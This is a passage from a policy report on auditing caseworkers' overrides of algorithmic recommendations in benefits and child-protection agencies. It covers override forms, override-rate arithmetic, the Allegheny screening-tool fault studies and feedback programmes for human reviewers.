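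If a supervisor refuses an override, the record should show the caseworker's proposal, the refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise, because the final outcome matches the recommendation, it will look as if the caseworker accepted the recommendation rather than objected to it.

### When two reviewers disagree

The agency should keep both reviewers' results. If the €420 from a blind re-decision of Pryce's case replaces the €180, the record no longer shows that the reviewers disagreed. The record should include each reviewer's result, reasons, time of decision and available evidence, and whether the second reviewer had seen the recommendation or the first result.

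The record should also show who settled the disagreement and what it was about. Two caseworkers may have had different facts, read the same rule differently, or weighed the same facts differently. In this case they had the same pay data, but only one opened the screen with the dates.

When a group makes the decision, the case file needs an extra field for a short note of any dissent and the fact behind it. The Douglas County teams worked by consensus, so a form with one box for the result would have hidden disagreements within the team. In one meeting, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but then saw a score of 16, and a caseworker urged the others to reconsider the child's cuts. The team changed its decision. If it had not, the only record of the caseworker's objection would have been the researchers' recording.

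### A sample override form

The form below shows how the record of 9 June might have looked if Pryce's case had been in the sample for provisional views and her caseworker had opened the second screen.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case and recommendation | HB-20417, decision 6: reduce from €420 to €180 | Software |
| Provisional view | Continue at €420. Saved at 14:04, before the recommendation appeared | Caseworker |
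| Decision | Full override: continue at €420 | Caseworker |
| Main reason | Code 9: the rule does not fit the law or the case | Caseworker |
| Deciding fact and source | "€730 on 2 May and €730 on 30 May are two months' wages." Pay screen; application form | Caseworker |
| Suspected fault in the system (optional) | "It adds up late wages." | Caseworker |
| Could this affect other claimants? | Yes: anyone whose employer pays late | Caseworker |
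| Approval | Not needed, because the payment continues | Software |
| Time of entry | 9 June, 14:06. Any later change becomes a new entry | Software |

The caseworker types two short sentences and selects the rest from lists. A caseworker who accepts a cut should fill in the same form, with the same required fields and the same period for changes.

### Signs that the recording has failed

If one code accounts for most overrides, caseworkers may be choosing whichever comes first in the list. The agency can test this by changing the order for half of its staff. But after a rule like INC-04 goes live, hundreds of overrides could correctly share code 9, so someone should read a sample of the written reasons before blaming the staff.

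Copied text is another warning sign. The agency's check for repeated entries will miss generic text that a language model might word differently each time for a caseworker in a hurry. A better test is whether the entry includes a fact specific to the case, which a phrase like "considered all the circumstances" does not.

Reasons recorded late are also a warning sign, especially if staff entered many of them after the decision letter went out or on the day a complaint arrived.

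The hardest failure to detect is staff raising problems outside the official system. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a system for watchlist checks at the border. Staff could no longer correct records themselves and had no dedicated channel for reporting errors. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), they sent 87 requests in ten days to the team that had corrected the old system's records, but that team could not change records in Helios. The ministry also acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. Helios is not an example of officials overriding an AI recommendation, but an agency that counted only the objections in its official log could miss similar requests. Agencies should also look for private spreadsheets, messages to former colleagues, and inputs that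 staff changed just before accepting a recommendation.

The ICO and the AP suggest a more direct check, *mystery shopping*, in which the agency gives reviewers deliberately misleading material to see whether they notice. Pryce's agency could add ten invented claims with obvious wage errors to the month's work. If caseworkers reject eight but the log contains only five overrides with a usable reason, they missed two errors and the form failed to capture three that they caught. The agency must keep these claims out of its payment system and official counts. The AP also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm, so the agency should tell them in advance that it runs these tests and will not punish anyone for missing an error.

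## What override figures show and what they hide

An agency with a sound log can easily calculate its override rate, but the rate is open to misreading. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that caseworkers follow it blindly, while a high rate may mean that the system is poor or that caseworkers distrust a good one. To tell which explanation is right, the agency needs to know how many recommendations were wrong, including those that nobody questioned.

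### Two systems with the same override rate

Suppose the housing agency runs two systems, A and B, on 10,000 cases each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every case has one right answer and that a caseworker who overrides a wrong recommendation always chooses that answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 258 | 258 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Overrides that were justified | 160 (62%) | 168 (65%) |
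| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers caught | 80% | 17% |
| Sound recommendations that caseworkers overrode | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted | 40 | 832 |
| Wrong final decisions | 138 | 922 |

A leaves 138 wrong decisions (40 errors that caseworkers accepted plus 98 sound recommendations that they overrode), and B leaves 922 (832 plus 90). An agency that logged its overrides and checked whether each was justified would know only the first three rows, where B looks slightly better.

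The missed errors are all among the 9,742 acceptances, which the agency has no particular reason to reopen. Checking whether caseworkers improve on the system does not reveal the problem either. Without caseworkers, A would have produced 200 wrong decisions and B 1,000. Caseworkers reduced that number by 62 under A and 78 under B. By that measure they look more useful under B, even though they missed five out of six errors there.

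The remedies differ too. Under A, most of the remaining errors come from caseworkers overriding sound recommendations, so they may need clearer guidance on when to accept a recommendation. Under B, 90% come from wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted, so the agency should repair or withdraw the system.

### Finding the errors that nobody caught

To estimate the missed errors, the agency can draw 400 acceptances at random and re-decide them blind. The sample should contain about two errors under A, where 0.4% of acceptances are wrong, and about 34 under B, where 8.5% are.

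A sample gives a range rather than an exact total. If the agency found 34 errors in a sample of 400 acceptances, the true number among all its acceptances would probably lie between 560 and 1,100. If it found two, the range would be about 6 to 175. The ranges are wide but do not overlap, so 400 cases are enough to tell A from B. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours.

When the second caseworker disagrees with the first, either of them may be wrong. If second caseworkers make mistakes in 3% of cases, they will raise about 12 false alarms in a sample of 400, which would far outnumber the two real errors under A. A third person therefore has to review the evidence and settle each disagreement.

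Blind re-decision also misses mistakes that everyone makes. If caseworkers follow a manual that wrongly applies rule INC-04 to Pryce's wages, both will reach the same wrong figure of €180. Someone should check part of the sample against the regulations instead of the manual.

The agency may want to check a larger share of cuts, because mistakes there do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 acceptances cut or stop a payment and 8,742 do not, and the agency re-decides 200 of each. If it finds 20 errors among the cuts (10%) and two among the rest (1%), it can estimate about 100 errors in the first group and 87 in the second, or 187 in all. Applying the combined error rate of 5.5% (22 of 400) to all 9,742 acceptances would give 536, which is too high because cuts make up half the sample but only about a tenth of the acceptances.

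The agency can measure the catch rate directly with *planted test cases*, the invented claims used in mystery shopping. If it adds 50 faulty claims to the month's work, caseworkers should catch about 40 under A and eight under B. Ten claims would be too few for a firm estimate, because eight catches out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The agency should also plant some sound recommendations that look odd, to learn how often caseworkers override those.

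Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Most caseworkers would question a monthly wage of €73,000, but fewer would notice two late payments. The agency can test for this under B, where it knows of 168 corrective overrides and estimates about 832 missed errors, a catch rate of 17%. If caseworkers catch 60% of the planted errors, the planted errors are probably too easy.

Successful appeals reveal errors that internal checks missed, but their number depends on who appeals. Suppose two offices each wrongly cut 100 people's payments. An advice centre near the first office helps 30 of them appeal and win, while only five win appeals against the second. The first office then looks six times worse. Claimants also have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour. For each successful appeal, the agency should record whether the official had accepted or overridden the system's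 recommendation. It should not treat a low number of appeals as proof of accuracy.

### Breaking the total down

An average can conceal a group that the safeguard does not protect. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants under system A work shifts, and their cases divide like this:

| | Shift workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 140 |
| Corrective overrides | 20 | 140 |
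| Overrides of sound recommendations | 6 | 92 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Missed errors | 40 | 0 |

The override rates are equal, and the overall catch rate is still 80%. But caseworkers catch only a third of the errors affecting shift workers, and every error they miss affects a shift worker. An agency that compared only override rates would conclude that it treated both groups alike.

The direction of overrides also matters. If 250 of the 258 keep a payment that the system recommended cutting, either the system recommends cuts too readily or caseworkers are too reluctant to make them. Re-deciding cases in both directions can show which.

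Override rates also need careful comparison between offices, because one office may serve more people with irregular wages. Planting the same test claims in every office gives a fairer comparison than the raw rates. Breaking overrides down by score band shows where caseworkers disagree with the system. Ideally, overrides cluster where the model is least certain, while a cluster at high confidence may point to a fault in the inputs. Rates for small groups are unstable, so an office with 50 decisions a month should wait for a year's figures before drawing conclusions.

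### The 2026 checklist as a benchmark

The EDPS includes several of these measures in its May 2026 checklist for EU institutions, which it offers for self-assessment and not as a formal compliance test. Under the checklist, institutions should set indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and report them regularly to management. They should also record and analyse every override and document how often reviewers agree with each other.

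The checklist also calls for planting anomalies regularly and measuring both accuracy and speed, provided the anomalies do not harm the people affected or the reviewers' performance. Reviewers should sometimes decide without the system's help. Auditors should sample the logs, for example 10% of them, including both positive and negative outcomes.

For the housing agency, a 10% sample is 1,000 logs a month. An auditor who only reads the logs will see that Pryce's caseworker accepted a cut after 38 seconds, but not that the cut was wrong. Some of the sampled cases therefore need to be decided afresh. The agency would also have to add override figures broken down by direction, claimant group, office and score band, which the checklist does not mention.

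The EDPS warns that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. But an agency that judged readiness by override frequency would consider system B ready, because caseworkers intervened in fewer than 3% of cases.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A payslip can show whether the recommendation in Pryce's case was wrong. But a bail judge or child-protection worker has to rely on a forecast, and often only one of the possible decisions reveals whether it was right. If a judge releases a defendant whom a tool rated as dangerous, the court will learn whether the defendant returns for trial, but if the judge detains one whom the tool rated as safe, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the known outcome they score a prediction against.

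Suppose a tool recommends investigating 100 reports of child neglect. Staff investigate 60, but override the tool on the other 40 and close them without investigation. Harm later comes to light in four of those 40 cases. At most 90% of the overrides were right, and the true figure could be as low as zero, because nobody investigated the other 36 cases.

Overrides in the opposite direction are easier to assess, because when staff investigate a report that the tool rated low, they learn something about the family. An agency can therefore have good evidence about these overrides and almost none about the other kind.

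An investigation can also change the outcome. If a social worker arranges treatment for a parent and the child stays safely at home, the report may look like a false alarm in the data, even though the investigation kept the child safe.

A benefits agency can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of claims, whatever the system recommended. Investigating families at random would be far more intrusive, so researchers instead look at outcomes that are recorded whatever the agency decides, such as hospital visits, or compare strict and lenient officials who receive similar cases. Researchers can also learn from a software fault if someone can later work out what the system should have shown.

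### The fault in Allegheny County

Such a fault occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The original version used government records to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove each child from home and how likely someone was to report the child again. Staff saw the highest of these estimates as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score for any child was 18 or more, the software flagged the report for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

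Some live database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could miss parts of a family's history. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right, but sometimes it was far off. Later recalculation gave the score the tool should have displayed. That score was "correct" only in the sense that the model had the right inputs, and it was still a forecast.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the two scores to test whether staff followed the tool when it was wrong. It analysed 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice, leaving out allegations that the law required the county to investigate. If staff had followed the screen blindly, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike.

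Staff did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

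Staff also rejected some false flags. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it flagged. They had to persuade a supervisor before closing a wrongly flagged report.

#### How far the result holds

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that they could partly predict the fault's errors from the features of a case. This complicates the comparison, because staff might have been responding to real differences between families that even the correct score did not capture.

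The researchers compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the member of staff. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Among investigated reports, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen a case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score was too low. These families seemed to be at greater risk, which supports the view that staff used other information well. But the researchers had data on these outcomes only for the reports that staff investigated.

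The results for false flags were less reassuring. Staff investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, which may be a sign of automation bias, but only 41 reports were wrongly flagged and the difference could have been due to chance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because false flags may influence staff even if staff resist them more often than correct flags.

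*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found a similar imbalance in 14,475 reports. After controlling for the displayed score and other features of the case, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low, but only about four points less likely when it was too high. Among reports without a flag, scores that were too high made no clear difference. Staff may have worried more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. A single override rate would not have shown that staff responded differently to the two kinds of error.

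Long-serving, newer and temporary staff compensated for the fault to a similar degree, although newer staff followed the score slightly more closely overall. Cheng and Chouldechova caution that they studied patterns in decisions and could not judge their quality, because they lacked reliable data on whether children had suffered harm.

Staff corrected for the fault case by case without knowing it existed, and it lasted until February 2019. A monthly count of investigations by score band might have revealed the fault sooner, since staff were investigating around 30% of reports with the lowest displayed scores.

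De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could compensate because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the missing history was intact. Many staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not show which facts lay behind a score. Showing them might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

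### Whether overrides widen or narrow racial gaps

Researchers have also used the Allegheny data to study whether staff discretion makes decisions fairer or less fair. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions staff made using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. They repeated the analysis after the county sent them corrected data in April 2022.

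According to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. In GroupLens' blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), most staff said they had not set out to reduce the gap but had looked at the whole situation. One dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present.

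The comparison makes staff look a little better than it should, because the tool acting alone would have led to far more investigations of children than the county carried out. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and nine for staff using the tool. But the gap had also been nine points before staff had the tool, so in their data the tool had made no difference to the gap.

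Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, consider the tool-alone comparison purely theoretical because the tool was not designed to work without staff. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's launch and found that the gap between Black and white families fell by 3.3 points, from 10.9. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool.

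| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap for staff with the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | Not calculated |

Staff can have narrowed the gap in the tool's recommendations while the tool narrowed the gap in staff decisions, because the two claims use different starting points. The studies still disagree about how much difference the tool made. They cover different years and define the groups differently, and Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap partly returned over time.

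The reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of it to the flag that made investigation the default. Judging by their figures, the county seems to have begun investigating more white children at high risk, whom it had previously missed. If they are right, limiting overrides reduced the gap, even though overrides reduced it in the comparison with the tool alone. An agency therefore cannot assume that either more or less discretion will make its decisions fairer.

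Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated errors, using closed reports that involved a child who entered foster care within six months. After the launch, these reports fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. The measure doesn't capture harm the authorities never learned about.

Two other results show how easily override figures can change. In their first analysis, the team led by Cheng and Stapleton found that the tool alone was more accurate (51.0%) than staff who used it (46.5%). With the corrected data, staff were more accurate (50.4%) than the tool (48.4%). The team concluded that it could no longer say which was more accurate. The results changed with the data used and the reports left out, so an agency should publish its rules for choosing both along with its figures.

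The software fault also created what looked like a racial difference in how staff used the score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 points more likely to investigate reports about Black children. The difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for the fault, which had more often made white children's scores too high. Without a record of both scores, an auditor might have attributed the whole difference to prejudice.

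### Field evidence from other places

In a field experiment, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether child-protection staff could see a risk score. In *Better Together?* (2025), they report that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they also found fewer hospital visits for child injuries. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and measuring hospital visits avoids much of the selective-labels problem, since an injured child may go to hospital whether or not anyone investigated. But only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the result on race may not apply in a place like Allegheny County.

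The results suggest that the score freed staff to concentrate on other important details in a report. If so, a tool can improve decisions even when staff do not simply follow it, and the agency could not measure the tool's value by counting how often staff accepted its score.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that teams investigated fewer low-risk families when the score was available, with little change for high-risk families. The effect faded even though recorded use of the tool seemed to increase.

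This evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but the researchers concede later in the paper that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score of the reports was the same. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of that difference existed before the launch.

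The researchers also say the score would have predicted removals from home better than staff decisions did. But this comparison favours the tool, because staff must apply a legal test to the current allegation, which the tool ignores by design.

Evidence from bail courts is less favourable to human judgment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used methods designed for outcomes that are visible only in some cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10%, whom a court-wide average would have hidden, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

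### Why the results differ

How well people can correct a tool depends largely on the kind of mistake it makes. Staff in Allegheny County were often correcting for missing facts that they could look up. The bail judges were trying to improve on a forecast of future behaviour, which even a careful person can check against very little. Pryce's case is closer to Allegheny County's, since the evidence of the error was on the second screen. Her agency can reasonably expect caseworkers to catch such errors if they look.

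Time and independent information also help reviewers find errors. In Allegheny County, a call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes, while the teams in the western county had about 15 minutes for each report. A caseworker who has 38 seconds and sees only the system's summary is unlikely to find an error in it.

The form of the output affects decisions too. A flag that makes investigation the default and requires approval to close a report influences staff more than a number alone. The caseworkers Eiermann and colleagues observed in Douglas County saw only a number and largely discounted it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and require written reasons for any override. That might stop staff from ignoring a useful tool, but it would also make false flags harder to override.

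Because of these differences, an agency cannot assume that a catch rate measured elsewhere applies to its own staff. The Allegheny results are good evidence that experienced staff can compensate for a fault, but not that staff at a housing office with a different screen and workload will do so.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies, which assume that officials can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research Green reviews suggests that people mostly cannot. He argues that the rules therefore give a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify faulty or controversial tools and lets them blame frontline staff when things go wrong.

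Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public could then review this justification and approve or reject it.

System B illustrates Green's point. Its caseworkers have the power to override, use it 258 times and are usually right when they do. An agency could truthfully report all this while leaving 922 people with the wrong decision.

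Evidence gathered before launch cannot reveal every fault. The false zeros in Allegheny County arose in live database queries, and a test on clean historical data could have missed them. Until the county fixed the queries, staff judgment was one of the few protections for children whose scores were too low. Preventing staff from using their judgment because people often perform badly in other settings would have exposed more of those children to harm.

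But that protection was uneven, because staff rarely compensated when a score was too high. The fault also continued for more than two years. Agencies that rely on human reviewers should therefore measure what those reviewers catch. If caseworkers at the housing agency find only eight of 50 planted errors, the agency should stop citing their review as a safeguard until the result improves.

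## Turning disagreements into corrections

An override corrects one decision and leaves the system as it was. To protect the next claimant with late wages, the agency has to find out why its caseworkers disagree with the system and correct the cause. The work has seven steps:

1. Group the disagreements by reason, rule, input and type of claimant.
2. Read a sample of files from each group to find the cause.
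3. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
4. Test the remedy on past cases with a known right answer.
5. Release it in a few offices first.
6. Record what changed and why.
7. Check some months later whether the errors have become rarer.

### Checking whether reviewers agree with each other

Before blaming the system for overrides, the agency should check whether its officials agree with each other when they decide the same cases without it. If two experienced caseworkers often disagree about the same file, an override may depend more on who handled the case than on any fault in the recommendation.

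The percentage of cases on which they agree can mislead. Two officials who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the files. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for this. Suppose two caseworkers separately decide the same 200 applications, without seeing a recommendation:

| | Second approves | Second refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approves | 150 | 18 | 168 |
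| First refuses | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

They agree on 170 applications, or 85%. The first approves 84% of the applications and the second 81%. If they had approved at those rates without regard to the files, both would have approved 0.84 × 0.81 = 68.04% of them and both would have refused 0.16 × 0.19 = 3.04%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 71.1%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

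(0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table also shows that the problem is with refusals, since both refused only 20 of the 50 applications that at least one of them refused.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the officials. If the two officials had both approved 85 applications, both refused another 85, and disagreed on the other 30, with each approving 15 that the other refused, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would have been 0.70. An agency should therefore be wary of comparing kappas between benefits with very different refusal rates.

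Officials who apply the same rules can disagree more than their managers expect. In 2014 Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, began a trial with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The county randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to lead the inspection and scoring violations independently. When two inspectors saw the same conditions, they disagreed nearly 60% of the time.

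The county used these disagreements to choose topics for training. At weekly meetings the inspectors in the peer-review group discussed photographs from restaurants, clarified the code and talked about how to use their discretion. Peer review raised the number of violations they detected by 17% to 19% on average. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations before, so the group became more consistent. Ho reports that the inspectors learned from each other, although managers had feared they would resent being watched. The county kept the practice.

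Random assignment makes this good evidence that the programme changed how inspectors worked, but not that every extra citation was right. Because the inspectors received joint visits, meetings and training together, nobody can tell which mattered most. A housing agency could copy the cheapest part by having pairs of caseworkers decide the same 20 files separately each month and then meet to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

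### Finding the cause

Reason codes are the obvious way to group overrides, but the agency should first check that staff record meaningful reasons. Hospital software has long warned doctors about risky prescriptions and asked for a reason when they dismiss a warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million dismissed warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

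People may have a sensible reason for overriding advice without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of them were putting off a decision, perhaps because the alert came at a bad moment. A developer who counted all 742 overrides as wrong advice would have tried to correct advice that doctors mostly hadn't disputed.

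Some overrides are mistakes. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged that 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings were inappropriate because they put patients at risk or made treatment less effective. Someone therefore has to read a sample of files from each group before the agency changes anything.

Suppose the housing agency's caseworkers log 900 overrides in three months, and 210 of them carry code 9, "the rule does not fit the law or the case". Rule INC-04 accounts for 150 of those 210, and in 138 of the 150 the claimant received two wage payments in one month and none the month before. Only about 2% of all claims have that pattern, so late wages are the likely cause of these overrides.

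The agency can now search all its records for the same pattern. It finds 620 recommendations to cut benefits, of which caseworkers overrode 138 and accepted 482. If the agency had looked only at overrides, it would have missed more than three-quarters of the claimants who may have lost money.

Different causes leave different traces and need different remedies:

| Cause | What the records tend to show | How to confirm it | Remedy |
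|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source data | Caseworkers keep correcting the same field, or figures from the same employer | Compare the stored input with the original document | Correct the data at its source and rerun the affected cases |
| Model error | The inputs are right and the rule is clear, but experienced caseworkers reach a different result from the model | Rerun the model on the stored inputs and have a panel decide the cases blind | Repair or retrain the model, or stop showing recommendations for that group |
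| Unclear rule | Experienced caseworkers split on the same facts | Ask each of them which rule they applied | Obtain a policy decision, publish it, then change the software to match |
| Misleading screen | Caseworkers who open a second screen override; those who don't, accept | Try a new layout with some of the staff | Put the deciding facts next to the recommendation |
| Untrained reviewer | A few caseworkers differ from their colleagues on one type of case | Give them and their colleagues the same test cases | Train them on that type of case and allow enough time |
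| Legitimate discretion | Reasons cite hardship or other matters that the law lets officials weigh | Have a lawyer check that each result was open to the official | Leave the decisions alone, but check that similar claimants receive similar treatment |

A software fault may lie in when the software acts rather than in what it calculates. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several examples from hospitals. One alert prompted doctors to check a patient's home medicines, but also appeared if they opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another was meant to find suicidal patients, but relied on the general list of a patient's past and present problems instead of the reason for admission.

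One group of disagreements can have several causes. In Pryce's case, the rule did not account for late pay, and the first screen did not show the dates. The agency can add the dates to that screen within days, but deciding how to count the wages may take months.

### When the rule is unclear

The phrase "income for the month" leaves the agency several ways to treat Pryce's wages. Counting pay by when she earned it would fix her case, but the agency would need to know which period each payment covers, and casual employers may not report that. Averaging pay over three months would reduce the effect of late wages, but it would delay help for people who had just lost their jobs.

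That choice determines who gets money, so the agency's policy officials, not its data scientists, have to make it with legal advice or ask the minister to amend the regulations. They should publish the answer so that caseworkers, claimants and appeal bodies all work from the same rule.

Retraining the model on overrides would change its recommendations without anyone deciding what the rule should be. The model might stop recommending benefit cuts for hotel cleaners paid twice in a month, because caseworkers had often overridden those cuts. A nurse whose wages came late once might still lose benefits, because the training data contained few nurses like her. The recommendations would look better on average, but no document would state the new rule, and the next retraining could change it again.

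#### Feedback to Social Security judges

The US Social Security Administration used patterns of error to train individual judges and to find unclear policies. Its administrative law judges decide claims for disability benefits, and its Appeals Council can *remand* a decision, or send it back for reconsideration. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how Council members saw the same reasons for remands year after year. Remanding cases did not change how judges worked, and neither did occasional reports based on small samples.

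In March 2008 the Council began recording its findings as coded data. Its members had mapped the agency's rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. Staff reviewing a decision answered the relevant questions from a set that grew to more than 500, and their answers showed where a judge had skipped a step or misapplied a policy. The Council also reviewed a random sample of between 3,500 and 7,100 decisions a year, mostly awards that nobody had appealed, so it did not rely only on cases that claimants challenged.

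The data came to cover about 170 types of error. The Council wrote short training modules for many of them and began linking these modules to a program that showed judges how their work compared with their colleagues' work. A judge who repeatedly made one mistake could then study that mistake instead of attending a general course. When charts showed that nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the Council concluded that the policy was probably unclear and needed rewriting.

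Between financial years 2010 and 2014, remands fell from 21.77% of the Council's completed cases to 14.34%. The agency's inspector general reported on judges who decided many cases and granted most of them, and found quality problems in 66% of the decisions it identified for 2010 and 28% of those for 2013.

Some of the improvement may have had other causes. The agency also limited judges' caseloads and monitored unusual judges more closely, and there was no comparison group. The Council itself was working faster, completing about 146 reviews per employee in 2013 compared with 100 in 2011, so it may have missed more errors. Federal courts provide a more independent check. The cases they sent back were equivalent to 49.54% of new court cases in 2010 and 37.24% in 2013, but rose to 47.39% in 2014. Ray and Lubbers disclose that Ray helped to run the programme.

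Although the judges were not using AI, the case gives agencies a workable model of feedback. It also shows that agencies need to protect the people whose work they study. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended that the agency choose cases for review by neutral criteria and not use the selection of a case to evaluate or discipline judges.

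### Why overrides make poor training data

If a model error caused the disagreement, the agency may want to retrain the model. The quickest way is to treat each caseworker's final decision as the correct label, but this would teach the model many wrong answers.

Under the earlier system B, for example, the 832 errors that caseworkers accepted would enter the training data as correct, far outnumbering the 168 they corrected. Caseworkers would also be more likely to accept errors that take an understanding of the rules to spot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. Rule INC-04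 produces errors of this last kind, so the training labels would be least reliable for the cases where the agency most needs them.

The amount of work a correction takes also affects how many corrections people make. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. However, the requirement changed which errors would reach the next model.

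Reviewers' decisions also stop being independent once they have seen a recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, AI recommendations improved overall performance but pulled the experts' answers towards the AI's. The pull was stronger under time pressure and weaker among experts with more experience or confidence. A caseworker who would have left a benefit at €420 might settle on €300 after seeing a recommendation of €180. The record would show a partial override, and a model trained on it would learn €300 as the correct amount.

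A handful of people may make most of the overrides. If five of a hundred caseworkers make 300 of the month's 500 overrides, a model retrained on them will largely copy those five people's habits, whether they reflect expertise or prejudice. Attitudes to AI can also affect who objects. Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct answers. The ICO warns that reviewers can corrupt a system, and wants organisations to be able to re-review decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

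### Better ways to learn from officials

#### Expert panels

The most dependable labels come from a panel that decides a sample of cases again from scratch. The agency draws the cases at random, taking extra cases from the groups where caseworkers and the system disagree. Three experienced officials then decide each case separately, without seeing the recommendation, the original decision or each other's answers. Otherwise, they might agree only because the same recommendation influenced them. The panel then meets to discuss the cases it split on and records its reasons. If it can't settle a case, it should mark the case as unclear.

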